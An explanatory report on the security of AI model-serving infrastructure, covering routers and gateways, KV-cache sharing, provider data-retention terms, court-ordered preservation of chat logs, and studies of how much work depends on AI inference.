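# The security of AI model-serving infrastructure and how critical it has become

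## What is model-serving infrastructure, and what happens to a request inside it?

Model-serving infrastructure is the software, hardware and networks that carry requests to a trained AI model, run it and return its output. Engineers call running a trained model "inference" to distinguish it from training, the process that produces the model. Large models need expensive specialised chips, so most people and companies do not run them themselves. They send text over the internet to an inference provider, a company that runs models for others, and usually pay by the amount of text processed.

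A model's weights are the numbers learned in training, often hundreds of billions of them, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Tokens are the pieces of text the model takes in and puts out, typically a short word or part of a longer one. Answering a request doesn't change the weights, but the customer's text passes through the memory of several machines and may end up in the logs of several companies.

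### From the laptop to the chip

When a developer asks a coding assistant to fix a failing test, the assistant, a program on the developer's laptop, sends a request to a model running elsewhere. The request contains the model's name, a system prompt (standing instructions from the assistant's maker), definitions of the tools the model may use, and the conversation so far. The model replies with a tool call, such as an instruction to run the tests. The assistant runs them on the laptop, appends the result and sends the whole conversation again. By the end of the task, the request may contain much of the company's source code, along with any passwords in the files.

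The request may first reach a gateway. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the assistant Claude Code, describes a gateway as a proxy that the customer's organisation runs between the assistant and the provider. The gateway holds the provider's key, and developers log in to it with lesser credentials. Anthropic says a gateway lets the company track usage by developer, enforce budgets, log every model request and switch provider without reconfiguring each developer's laptop. It also puts the keys and a record of the traffic in one place. Anthropic asks gateway operators to inspect requests without modifying them, because edits break features of the assistant. This advice concerns compatibility, and an operator who edits carefully can still change instructions or replies.

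The request may next reach a router, a service that passes it to one of many inference providers. An outside company usually runs the router. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) reports reasons for adding one.

Developers use services that route requests to model providers for mostly practical reasons: managing keys, moving between models, cutting costs and switching to another provider when one fails. OpenRouter, one such service, by default picks a provider based on measured price, throughput, latency and reliability.

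A router's operator can read the traffic that passes through it, even when every connection is encrypted. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the router ends the client's encrypted session and opens a separate one to the provider. In between, it holds prompts, tool definitions, tool results, replies and any credentials in the traffic as plain text. OpenRouter says that, with some exceptions, it does not store prompts or responses unless the customer opts in. It does keep metadata such as token counts for each request, and it still has to read traffic in transit to screen it for child sexual abuse material.

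The inference provider's front-end servers receive the request, check the key, count usage and pick a machine. That machine runs an inference engine, such as the widely used vLLM or SGLang, which schedules requests and runs the model on the machine's chips. The engine splits the text into tokens, and the chips do the arithmetic. The chips normally work on unencrypted numbers, so anyone with full control of the machine can recover the prompt. That may include a cloud company that rents the hardware to the provider.

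| Hop | Usual operator | What the operator can read | What the operator could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | The customer's organisation | Prompts, replies, provider keys | Instructions, choice of provider, replies |
| Router | An outside company | Prompts, replies, tool calls, credentials in the text | Choice of provider and model, instructions, replies, reported usage |
| Provider's front end | The inference provider | Prompts, replies, account details | Model version, instructions, filters, replies |
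| Engine and chip | The provider, sometimes on rented machines | Tokens, cached state, weights | Weights, settings, any token of the answer |

The answer travels back through the same hops, a few tokens at a time. For a coding assistant, the reply is more dangerous than the request, because it may contain a shell command that the assistant will run with the developer's authority. Xie and colleagues point out that an altered tool call can still be well formed, and the client never receives the original for comparison. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) found that no provider enforces cryptographic integrity between the client and the model, so the assistant has no signature to check. If several intermediaries handled the request, a faulty reply may not show which of them caused the fault, according to *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

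### Why strangers share a chip

The engine answers a request in two phases. In the first, prefill, it processes the prompt, many tokens at once. For every token, each layer of the model computes a key and a value, two lists of numbers that the model uses to process later tokens. The engine stores them in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. In the second phase, decode, the model produces the answer one token at a time, and the engine adds new keys and values to the cache at each step.

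Decode uses a chip inefficiently when the chip serves only one request. *GAUSS* (2026) explains that every step re-reads the entire model to produce a single token. For a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each, the hardware would have to read 140 GB to produce a fragment of a word. Engines therefore batch requests, processing many in the same step so that one reading of the weights serves them all. With continuous batching, a waiting request can replace a finished one after any step.

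Multi-tenancy means serving many customers on the same machines at the same time, and batching makes it far cheaper than giving each customer a chip. Multi-tenancy also makes the engine a security boundary. In *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) stress that this software determines which customers sit in a batch together and which requests share cached state. Keeping customers apart depends partly on correct bookkeeping in a program that changes quickly.

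Memory gives a further reason to share. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, give the size of the KV cache for one token as

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number.

The 2 stands for one key and one value. Heads are parallel units within a layer, each with its own keys and values, and the head dimension is the length of each list. A model of the Llama-3.1-70B type has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128, and commonly uses 2 bytes per number:

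2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token.

A token of English is about four characters long, so the cache takes up about 80,000 times as much space as the text it represents. Ten thousand tokens need about 3.3 GB. For a context of 128,000 tokens, Li and colleagues put the cache at roughly 40 GB, which is half the memory of an 80 GB chip that also has to hold model weights.

If an assistant's system prompt and tool definitions come to 10,000 tokens and are identical for every user, storing a separate KV cache of that text for each of 100 simultaneous users would take 330 GB. With prefix caching, the engine reuses the KV cache when a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one, so it computes the cache for the shared text once and stores a single 3.3 GB copy.

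The cache also saves time. In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) tested a small model on an Nvidia A100 chip, using requests that shared an opening of 2,119 tokens. The cache cut the time to first token, the delay before the answer begins, from 149.6 milliseconds to 32.8. *Tutti* (2026) puts the reduction in cost per token at up to about 90%. Coding assistants gain more than most applications because they resend the conversation after every tool call. With that history in the cache, the engine processes only the new tokens, a step that *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) calls "append prefill".

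The engine matches prompts in blocks of tokens. According to vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, it computes a hash, a short fingerprint, from each block's tokens and the previous block's hash, so a block matches only if everything before it also matches. In vLLM's example, blocks hold four tokens and a new 14-token prompt shares its first ten tokens with an earlier prompt. The engine reuses the two full matching blocks, or eight tokens, and computes the other six. When memory runs short, it evicts the blocks that have gone unused the longest.

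By default, the fingerprint depends on the text, not the sender. Two customers whose requests open with the same text can therefore share cached blocks, and a faster reply can reveal to one that the other has already sent that text. vLLM lets operators add a salt, an extra value in the hash that limits reuse to requests with the same salt. Giving each customer a separate salt keeps the savings within that customer's conversations but loses those between customers. That loss is larger when customers have more text in common, so sharing across customers is more a commercial choice than a technical necessity.

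### Who runs the model

In the simplest arrangement, a developer serves its own model, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. The company that trained the weights also runs the engine and receives the prompts, even if it rents the chips.

Large clouds resell models that other companies developed. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS copies the developer's software into accounts that only AWS operates, and the developer has no access to customers' prompts or the logs, according to AWS's *Data protection*. AWS itself can access both. According to AWS's *Data retention*, customers who use some recent Claude models must permit human review by AWS, because the developer makes that a condition of offering the model.

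AWS also sells Claude Platform on AWS, which customers reach through the same cloud account, but Anthropic operates that service and processes the data outside the AWS security boundary (AWS, 2026). Anthropic's documentation lists Anthropic as the data processor for Claude Platform on AWS and AWS as the data processor for Bedrock. A company that has approved AWS as a supplier may therefore not have approved both services.

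Specialist hosts run open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights. Many hosts can sell the same model, and they compete on price and speed. Theft of the weights matters little to them, but like any other provider, they hold customers' prompts. They also choose the engine and its settings. Some store the weights at lower precision to save memory, which can change the model's answers even though its name stays the same.

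A router doesn't have to run any models itself. It adds its own policies to those of the providers behind it, and OpenRouter notes that each provider has its own rules on retaining data. Two identical requests may therefore go to companies with different retention rules, unless the customer restricts which providers can be used.

Resellers, or relays, occupy the same technical position as routers, and researchers often use one word for both. The difference is mainly commercial. A reseller sells access to well-known models through provider accounts that it controls, often below the official price. Wu and colleagues say customers come for the discount, for convenient payment or because a model is unavailable in their region. Customers usually cannot inspect what the reseller forwards. Some sellers are very informal. Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 services through Taobao, Xianyu and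 Shopify-hosted shops and collected 400 free ones from public communities.

Finally, an organisation can host a model itself by running an engine and open weights on its own chips. No outside company then needs to read its prompts, but the organisation must patch the engine, secure the servers and keep spare capacity. It also cannot use models whose developers keep the weights private.

### What there is to protect

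Security specialists divide the field into confidentiality, integrity and availability, and *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) sorts threats to language-model systems the same way. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the data. When it fails in a serving system, prompts, source code, keys or model weights leak. When integrity fails, the system returns altered outputs, from a wrong figure in a summary to a malicious shell command. When availability fails, the service stops or becomes too slow to use. Theft of computing capacity fits this scheme less neatly, because the thief may add to the victim's bill without reading any data or breaking anything.

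Choosing an arrangement means trading some of these properties for others. A router can improve availability by moving traffic away from a failed provider, but it adds a company that can read and alter all the traffic passing through it. Self-hosting removes the outside companies that could read the traffic, but it may leave the operator without a backup when the servers fail.

Availability also bears most directly on whether inference counts as critical infrastructure. US law, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*, defines the term as physical or virtual systems so vital that disabling or destroying them would have a "debilitating impact" on the country's security, its economy, or the health or safety of its people. Because this definition concerns the effects of losing a system, a provider could hold millions of sensitive conversations and still fall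 outside it if its customers could manage without the service. ARI's *The Invisible Backbone* argues for designating AI as a critical sector and explicitly includes the systems that deploy and serve models, though the government's framework for designation sets further tests.

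## What sensitive data do inference providers hold, and for how long?

A provider needs a customer's text only until it has answered the request, but most providers keep it longer, usually so the customer can reopen the conversation or the provider can look for misuse. How much they keep depends mainly on which product the customer bought and which features they use.

### What arrives and where it stays

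OpenAI's *Your data* sets out the rules for the company's API, the interface through which other software calls its models. It divides stored content into abuse monitoring logs, which OpenAI keeps to enforce its usage policies, and application state, which is whatever a feature must save in order to work. These were the defaults in November 2026:

| What reaches the API | Where it stays | Default period |
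|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers, with any source code, tool results or passwords in them | Abuse monitoring logs | Up to 30 days |
| The same text, when the Responses interface saves it | Application state | At least 30 days |
| Stored conversations | Application state | Until the customer deletes them |
| Uploaded files and fine-tuning jobs | Application state | Until the customer deletes them |
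| KV cache of the prompt | Encrypted, on the machine that holds the chip | Up to 24 hours |
| Account, usage and billing records | "System data", separate from customer content | Outside the controls on content |

The table has no separate row for passwords because a password that an agent reads from a file stays in the logs as long as the rest of the prompt. Fine-tuning, or further training a model on a customer's own examples, can leave a more concentrated store of sensitive data, because a company may build the dataset from years of its own cases.

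Consumer apps can collect much more than typed text. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists data that Gemini may collect depending on the features in use, including contacts, call and message logs, screen content and browser cookies that contain login information. Someone who steals a login cookie can often enter the account without the password.

The same data can also be stored in more than one place. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* states that deleting a chat does not delete a file saved separately from it. If a user disconnects a linked app, the data that earlier chats drew from it remains until the user deletes those chats, according to OpenAI's *How chat retention works in ChatGPT*. Memories, the notes an assistant keeps between conversations, may be stored by the provider or the customer. Google stores what users ask Gemini to save, while the memory tool in Anthropic's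 API writes to storage that the customer controls, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*.

### How much of it is sensitive

*CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) ran an automated detector of personal information over four public datasets of prompts. The detector flagged 24.3% of 702,151 prompts in ShareGPT, 27.2% of 10,000 in UltraChat, 19% of 39,283 in OASST1, and 76.1% of 553,869 in Flan, a collection of training exercises.

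These figures are a rough guide at best. The detector counts any name, place or date that looks personal, and Pennas and colleagues attribute the high Flan figure to exercises on topics such as Barack Obama's visit to Berlin. The detector can also miss a merger plan or a trade secret that names nobody. The datasets are a problem too, because ShareGPT contains conversations that users chose to publish, volunteers wrote OASST1 for research, and a model generated UltraChat's dialogues. People probably leave out the most sensitive details when they know that others will read a chat.

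The share of data found to be sensitive also depends on whether one counts tokens or prompts. In *CACHEPRUNE*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a different detector on a dataset of search queries and found that sensitive tokens made up 2.3% of the text users had written. A small share of tokens can still make a large share of prompts sensitive, since one account number in a prompt is enough.

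None of these datasets measures health, legal or financial use, but the providers' terms leave little doubt that such use is common. Anthropic and OpenAI both sign agreements under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, so that customers can send patients' records. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes customers who handle financial records, health data and confidential business plans. Google warns consumers not to rely on Gemini for medical, legal or financial help, which suggests that some of them ask for it.

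### What one coding session reveals

The public datasets also lack traffic from coding agents, which send far more than a person would type. A researcher writing for the SANS Internet Storm Center, a group that monitors attacks, put a decoy inference server on the internet. Outsiders found it and listed it in directories of "free" models, and it soon received a real coding session. Security Arsenal's *Malicious 'Free' LLM Endpoints Are Harvesting Coding-Agent Sessions* (2026) reports that the request contained the conversation history, a file listing, directory paths and the list of tools the agent could run. The agent sent all of this without any prompting from the server, though one session isn't enough to estimate how often this happens.

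Suppose that a developer at a payments company asks an agent why some refunds fail. Anyone who can read the session could learn the following:

- From the directory path, the developer's username and the name of the client.
- From the file listing, how the product fits together, perhaps including a feature the company hasn't announced.
- From the source code, the rules for approving a refund, which a fraudster would very much like to have.
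- From a configuration file, the database password and the key to the payment processor.
- From test results, the names of internal servers, and real customers' records if somebody copied them into the tests.
- From the list of tools, which commands the agent can run on the laptop.
- From the conversation itself, a fault that the company has not yet fixed.

Because each request repeats the earlier ones, a single log entry from late in the session may contain nearly all of this. Deleting the entry after 30 days helps protect the source code, but the password keeps working until the company changes it. Security Arsenal advises companies to replace every credential in the working folder if a session may have reached a hostile server.

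### Retention terms compared

Companies apply quite different rules to their consumer and business customers. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company keeps consumer data considerably longer if users allow training on their chats. It may then store de-identified copies for up to five years, and deleting a chat does not remove it from a model already trained on it.

Anthropic describes its default retention of business customers' API data in two ways. *How long do you store my organization's data?* promises deletion within 30 days, with exceptions. The more recent *API and data retention* says conversation content is not retained by default, except with certain powerful models. A cautious customer would plan for 30 days of retention.

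| Company | Consumer accounts | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Saved chats until deletion, then up to 30 days; temporary chats up to 30 days | API logs up to 30 days; Enterprise administrators set the period for saved chats |
| Anthropic | Saved chats until deletion, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years with permission to train | API content up to 30 days; saved chats under the customer's control |
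| Google | 18 months unless the user changes the setting; temporary chats 72 hours | Separate terms for work and school accounts |
| AWS (Bedrock) | No consumer service | Depends on the model |

AWS's Bedrock service hosts both Claude and open-weight models, and AWS lists the data-retention modes available for each model. The only mode available for Claude Fable 5 is "provider data share", and Bedrock blocks requests to the model from accounts with any other setting. Anthropic says the retained data stays in the cloud company's environment. For open-weight models, retention usually depends on the host's terms.

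Providers can keep some data for years beyond their standard retention periods. When Anthropic's safety systems flag a consumer's chat, Anthropic may keep the text for two years and the safety scores for seven. Google can keep chats that human reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes them. It disconnects these chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, but that step alone doesn't remove a name typed into the chat.

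A less obvious exception applies to Claude Code transcripts available through Anthropic's Compliance API, which lets an organisation's administrators obtain records of staff use. Anthropic stores these transcripts of local coding sessions for six years by default, unless the organisation sets a shorter period or has zero data retention for those sessions. The transcript of a session like the refund example could therefore still be stored after the developer has left the organisation.

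### What zero data retention covers

Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider promises, with some exceptions, not to store prompts and responses after processing a request. OpenAI and Anthropic offer it to business customers they approve, but not on consumer plans.

Caches are the mildest exception. Anthropic holds the KV cache in memory until it expires. OpenAI may store an encrypted KV cache for up to 24 hours on the machine that houses the chip. Anthropic also keeps the templates that customers supply for structured answers for up to 24 hours after their last use, and warns healthcare customers not to put patients' details in them.

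Some features cannot work without storage. Anthropic's API stores batches of requests for 29 days, data from code the model runs for up to 30 days, and uploaded files until they expire or the customer deletes them. Customers with a zero data retention (ZDR) arrangement can still use all of these features. Anthropic describes this as a choice to step outside the arrangement, but the engineer who makes the call may not know the arrangement exists. Under Anthropic's HIPAA setting, the API rejects most ineligible requests with an error, so Anthropic evidently could block them for ZDR customers too.

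Safety checks create further exceptions to zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years, and OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse for manual review, because the law requires it to report such material. ZDR also doesn't cover usage and billing records, or outside services that the model contacts, such as a website or another company's tool server.

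The largest exception concerns the best models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires at least 30 days' retention for its Fable and Mythos models, including Fable 5.2, which came out in November 2026. Anthropic's reason is that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests, so detecting it requires keeping them. That is a serious argument, but the requirement rules out zero data retention (ZDR), the strictest privacy setting, for the models that companies are most likely to want for their hardest work. Anthropic has, however, offered eligible customers ZDR on the Fable models for a limited time, and is introducing an option to keep the monitoring data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls.

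OpenAI proposes to avoid the trade-off with Private Safety Processing. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure, and OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. OpenAI still reserves the right to make a model ineligible for zero data retention (ZDR) for a particular customer, with advance written notice. A hospital or bank that relies on ZDR for compliance therefore cannot assume that the next model will support it, and usually cannot verify that the provider is honoring it.

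### How courts and police reach stored chats

A court order in 2025 showed ZDR customers how much the setting protected them. The New York Times had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other news publishers joined. They wanted users' conversations as evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. On May 13, 2025, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, told OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". Three days later, Wang refused to reconsider (Wang, 2025, *Order*).

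The instruction overrode OpenAI's normal deletion schedule. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), it covered data from ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team users and from API customers without ZDR, including deleted chats. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or the education plan. OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on September 26, 2025, but while the dispute continued the company still held some user data from April to September of that year.

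The parties separately disputed which chats OpenAI had to hand over. The publishers first asked for 120 million conversations, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI then proposed to search for relevant chats itself and produce only those. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported that Wang ordered it to produce the full sample and that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on January 5, 2026, rejecting OpenAI's objection that this would invade users' privacy. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the safeguards that had satisfied Wang: a sample far smaller than the tens of billions of existing logs, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order limiting use of the material.

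Identifying details were hard to remove well. OpenAI's software made more than 19 billion redactions in the sample, over a thousand per conversation by the judge's estimate, and Wang called the result "unusable". According to News Plaintiffs (2026), the publishers' request for sanctions, OpenAI produced a less redacted version in January 2026.

In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, describe these as anonymous conversations that had only recently come to light. OpenAI's deletion promise excludes chats it has already de-identified and separated from an account, so it can keep such copies after a user deletes the chat.

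In their July 2026 request, the publishers accuse OpenAI of deleting or compressing billions of conversations and of continuing to delete after the May 2025 order. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*, 2026). Wang asked both sides to propose a timetable for arguing the matter (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times*, 2026). In early November, there was still no summary judgment ruling on the copyright claims (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

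Almost none of the people whose chats were at stake were involved in the lawsuit. A company that relies on a 30-day deletion period is therefore exposed to its provider's legal disputes as well as its own. Police can also request data from the provider, and Google lists enforceable government requests among its grounds for processing Gemini data. Such a request can obtain only what the provider still has, so the retention period matters even before anyone is under suspicion.

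### Is this any different from email?

Saved chat histories are comparable to the email and files that companies have trusted to outside firms for decades. In both cases, the host can normally read the stored data, a court can demand it, and a thief can open it with a stolen login.

The comparison with email and file storage works less well for agents. An employee decides what to put in an email, but a coding agent gathers files by itself and may send things that nobody chose to disclose. A company can encrypt files before uploading them to a storage service and keep the only key, because the service doesn't need to read them. A model has to process the text unencrypted, although special hardware can limit who else sees it. Inference providers also have a reason to examine and keep content, because a customer might use the model to do harm.

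Inference providers can, however, retain less data than email services. An email service has to keep messages to be useful, and mailboxes grow for years. An inference provider can store almost nothing from an API request if the customer has zero data retention (ZDR), avoids the features that store data and picks a model that allows it.

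## Do essential services now depend on AI inference?

The amount of sensitive data that inference providers hold isn't enough to determine how much harm losing those providers would do. Adoption figures aren't enough either, although advocates of stronger protection often base their arguments on them.

People mean at least three things when they say that a service depends on AI. Use means that staff have an AI tool and some of them open it. Reliance means that work slows, gets worse or piles up without the tool. Criticality means that the tool's failure seriously harms people, the economy or national security. For example, a city could give every employee a chatbot, and during an outage its press office might take twice as long to write a notice while its water supply and ambulances ran normally. That city relies on AI a little, but not for anything critical.

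Four questions help to tell these conditions apart:

- Which function stops? In a benefits office, an outage might stop staff from summarising letters, or it might stop the payments.
- How long can it be down? A monthly payment run can usually wait a day. A call about a heart attack can't.
- What is the fallback? It might be another model, older software or a person, but people only count if enough of them are on duty and still know the job.
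- Would the fallback fail at the same time? A second model is little help if it runs in the same data centre, or if every other customer of the failed provider switches to it in the same hour.

An ambulance service might use a language model to transcribe calls and suggest how urgent each one is. If dispatchers still hear every call and can rank it themselves, an outage means some extra typing. But if the service has let the model handle routine callers and halved its number of dispatchers, the same outage leaves callers waiting. A survey of AI adoption would record both cases in the same way.

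### What the adoption figures count

Many counts of AI use combine hosted language models with much older kinds of machine learning. ARI counts fraud detection as AI adoption in finance, but cites a Treasury report that financial institutions have relied on it for over a decade. A fraud model, which scores how suspicious each payment is, is usually far smaller than a language model. A bank can run it on its own computers, so an outage at OpenAI or Anthropic need not affect it. The same is true of much of the machine learning that grid operators apply to sensor data, and of security software that has scanned logs for anomalies since the 1990s. Some of these systems may well be critical, but their use doesn't show that anyone depends on an inference provider.

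The US government publishes an inventory of its own AI uses, which leaves out the Defense Department and parts of the intelligence community. The 2025 edition lists 3,611 use cases, 105% more than in 2024, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the increase at 69%, apparently because it uses a higher total for 2024. Neither percentage is a good measure of growth in actual use. NASA's entries alone rose from 18 to 425, and its spokeswoman attributed the jump to fuller reporting, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

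Generative AI use grew very fast in federal agencies but still made up only about a quarter of their AI uses in 2024, according to the best official breakdown. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that 282 of 1,110 AI uses at 11 agencies were generative that year, up from 32 of 571 a year earlier. According to Brookings, nearly 60% of the 2025 use cases with a known status were pilots or at an earlier stage.

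Chatbots have spread much further among ordinary staff. A White House budget official said at an event covered by FedScoop that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had each given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), which argues for more federal protection of AI data centres, states that over 90% of federal workers are using AI or planning to. That figure includes people who don't use AI yet, and someone who uses a chatbot twice a week may hardly notice an outage.

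The inventory's closest measure of criticality is its "high-impact" label. Agencies gave this label to 445 use cases in 2025, about 12% of the total, because the AI's output was the "principal basis" for a consequential decision or action. The American Security Project infers from such systems, and from the spread of AI agents, that disruptions could endanger vital national functions. But the label measures only how much a decision relies on AI, and even a decision that relies on it entirely may be able to wait a week.

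The label also excludes some systems that staff would struggle to work without. For example, a model might sort 300 files by urgency before a caseworker decides each one. The model isn't the principal basis for any decision, but losing it would slow the whole office. Valerie Wirtschafter, the Brookings fellow who analysed the inventory, told FedScoop that the definition was "extremely narrow". Agencies had decided that 110 systems presumed to be high-impact were not, and many cited this definition.

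Some entries concern essential work. Brookings counts 17 uses at the Social Security Administration that support service delivery and benefits processing, and 170 at the Justice Department that support law enforcement. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital system and accounts for most of the government's high-impact entries, reports 166 health and medical uses, and the Department of Health and Human Services reports another 89. These categories can include software that analyzes scans or scores risk, so the counts don't measure how many clinicians need a hosted language model to treat patients.

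There is less evidence that emergency services depend on AI inference. The American Security Project includes emergency response among the fields where AI agents manage complex tasks, but this claim about use leaves open whether agents draft situation reports or decide where to send crews. Dispatch decisions can tolerate less delay than reports.

### Military use

The inventory excludes the Defense Department, so what the public knows about military use comes mostly from officials' announcements and press reports, many of which ARI has collected. In 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg made the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for military command and control, a "program of record", a status that normally brings long-term funding. The US military has also used AI tools on classified data for real-time targeting in its operations against Iran. ARI cites a Washington Post report that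 Claude was central to that campaign, even as Anthropic and the Pentagon were in open dispute. According to other press reports, Claude was also used in the operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela, though its exact role is classified.

This is stronger evidence of dependence than the use of an office chatbot, because the function matters and commanders may have only minutes, but it doesn't show that an operation would fail without the model. American forces chose targets long before language models existed, so in principle they could fall back on analysts working with older tools. Outsiders can't tell whether enough of those analysts remain or how much slower they would be. A model on a classified network may also run separately from the public service, in which case an ordinary commercial outage would not affect it.

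### What happened when programmers lost access

Some of the clearest figures on use come from software development. *Agentic Much?* (2026) examined 128,018 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and found traces of coding agents in 22% to 29% of them by February 2026. Most of that adoption happened between March and October 2025. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) cites OpenAI's count of more than 5 million weekly users for its coding agent, Codex, in June 2026.

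To measure how much programmers rely on a tool, researchers need to see what happens when programmers lose it against their will. Outages and bans create natural experiments that let researchers compare people who lost access with similar people who didn't.

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT from April 1, 2023 until late that month. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compares over 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the ban began and the four after. Experienced Italian programmers produced about as much as before, apart from a small fall in routine work such as debugging. Less experienced ones were about 10% more likely to record any output on the first two working days of the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that novices may lose time to a chatbot's mistakes because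 they are slower to spot them.

*Beyond Code* (2025) reports the opposite for novices, finding that the same ban cut their productivity by 15.2% and that they had not fully recovered four weeks after access returned. It found no significant change for intermediate and advanced users. The studies cover different periods, which may explain part of the conflict, but the effect on novices is still unsettled.

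Italian programmers also never lost access to AI altogether, because GitHub Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard remained available. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found tentative signs that Italians used virtual private networks to get round the block on ChatGPT. In 2023, a programmer typically copied snippets out of a chat window. Losing an agent that writes, tests and submits the whole change would disrupt work much more.

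On June 12, 2026, a US export control directive cut all customers off from Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who had stayed on the older Opus 4.8. During the suspension, about three quarters of the Fable 5 users' pull requests (proposed code changes) listed Opus 4.8 as the model used.

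Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests accepted within seven days by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval (−1.4 to +4.3) is consistent with no effect. Each developer opened about five pull requests a day before, during and after the suspension.

Hua's result is the best evidence that one model can replace another, but the conditions made substitution easy. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so nobody had had time to build workflows that depended on it. Developers moved to a model from the same company, in the same coding tool, and presumably under the same account. The measure was also unlikely to change much, because projects already accepted over 90% of the changes, and in a sample Hua checked, 95% of the pull requests were merged by the people who wrote them. A model that made the work better or less tiring might not affect these figures.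 Most importantly, the suspension removed only one model, and the rest of the industry kept running.

### Outages in financial markets

Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, studied what happens when a provider itself goes down. Wu compiled a registry of 5,868 outages at 30 AI and infrastructure providers, then matched outages at Anthropic and OpenAI with public records from Ethereum, a blockchain on which people trade digital assets. Trading bots there profit from small price differences between exchanges. The blockchain records both the release of a new bot and every trade it makes, so Wu could distinguish building software from running it.

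On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of addresses releasing new trading programs fell to 67% of its usual level (95% confidence interval: 49% to 92%), and two days later it was at 66%. Three days after the outage it rose to 123%, which suggests that some work was delayed rather than lost, though the rise could be due to chance. Over the four days, releases were about 15% below normal.

Bots that were already running kept trading, with arbitrage (trading on price differences) at 0.99 of its normal rate during outage hours across all the model developers. These bots have to act within milliseconds and a call to a hosted model takes seconds, so a language model can help write a bot but can't be part of each trade. The bots therefore rely on language models for their development but not their operation. Other industries probably have a similar split. For example, a bank's programmers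 may stop work during an outage while its payment system keeps running.

Wu could not see which traders used AI tools, and one person may control several addresses. Ethereum trading is also a small and unusual part of the software business. Liquidations, in which bots repay part of a failing loan in exchange for its collateral, did fall well below their usual level during outages. The drop did not closely match the start and end of outages, and Wu does not explain it.

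Lee reports in *Accounting for AI in the stock market* that trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange fell by roughly 6% during eight major ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023. The underlying study, *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025), found a larger effect for companies that had released news just before or during the outage. This is consistent with investors using ChatGPT to digest announcements, and is hard to explain by a general lull in the market.

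Small investors responded similarly, trading less during ChatGPT outages. Using five-minute intervals, *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) found that retail volume fell by 5.6% and the number of trades by 6.3%. The result held when days with company news or major economic announcements were excluded. Analysts relied on ChatGPT too. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues) found that during Italy's ban, analysts based there issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies.

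So some financial work slows without a chatbot, but the market still functions with 6% less trading. Cheng told Lee that fear of a shutdown caused by one tool's outage was "unwarranted because competing tools are available". He was referring to large institutions, which usually pay for several tools. His reasoning doesn't cover a failure that disables the competing tools at the same time, and an outage of ChatGPT alone can't show what such a failure would do.

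### What a short outage cannot show

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a diary study that asked ten frequent users of language models in South Korea, six of them students, to stop using them for four working days. Participants postponed some tasks, dropped others and lowered their standards. Searching took longer, and some participants had to rearrange their schedules or work overtime. A few turned to colleagues and found them more helpful than the model.

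The study had ten volunteers and no comparison group, so it can't provide an effect size. It may also understate reliance, because one student said she would not have taken part if a coding assignment had been due that week.

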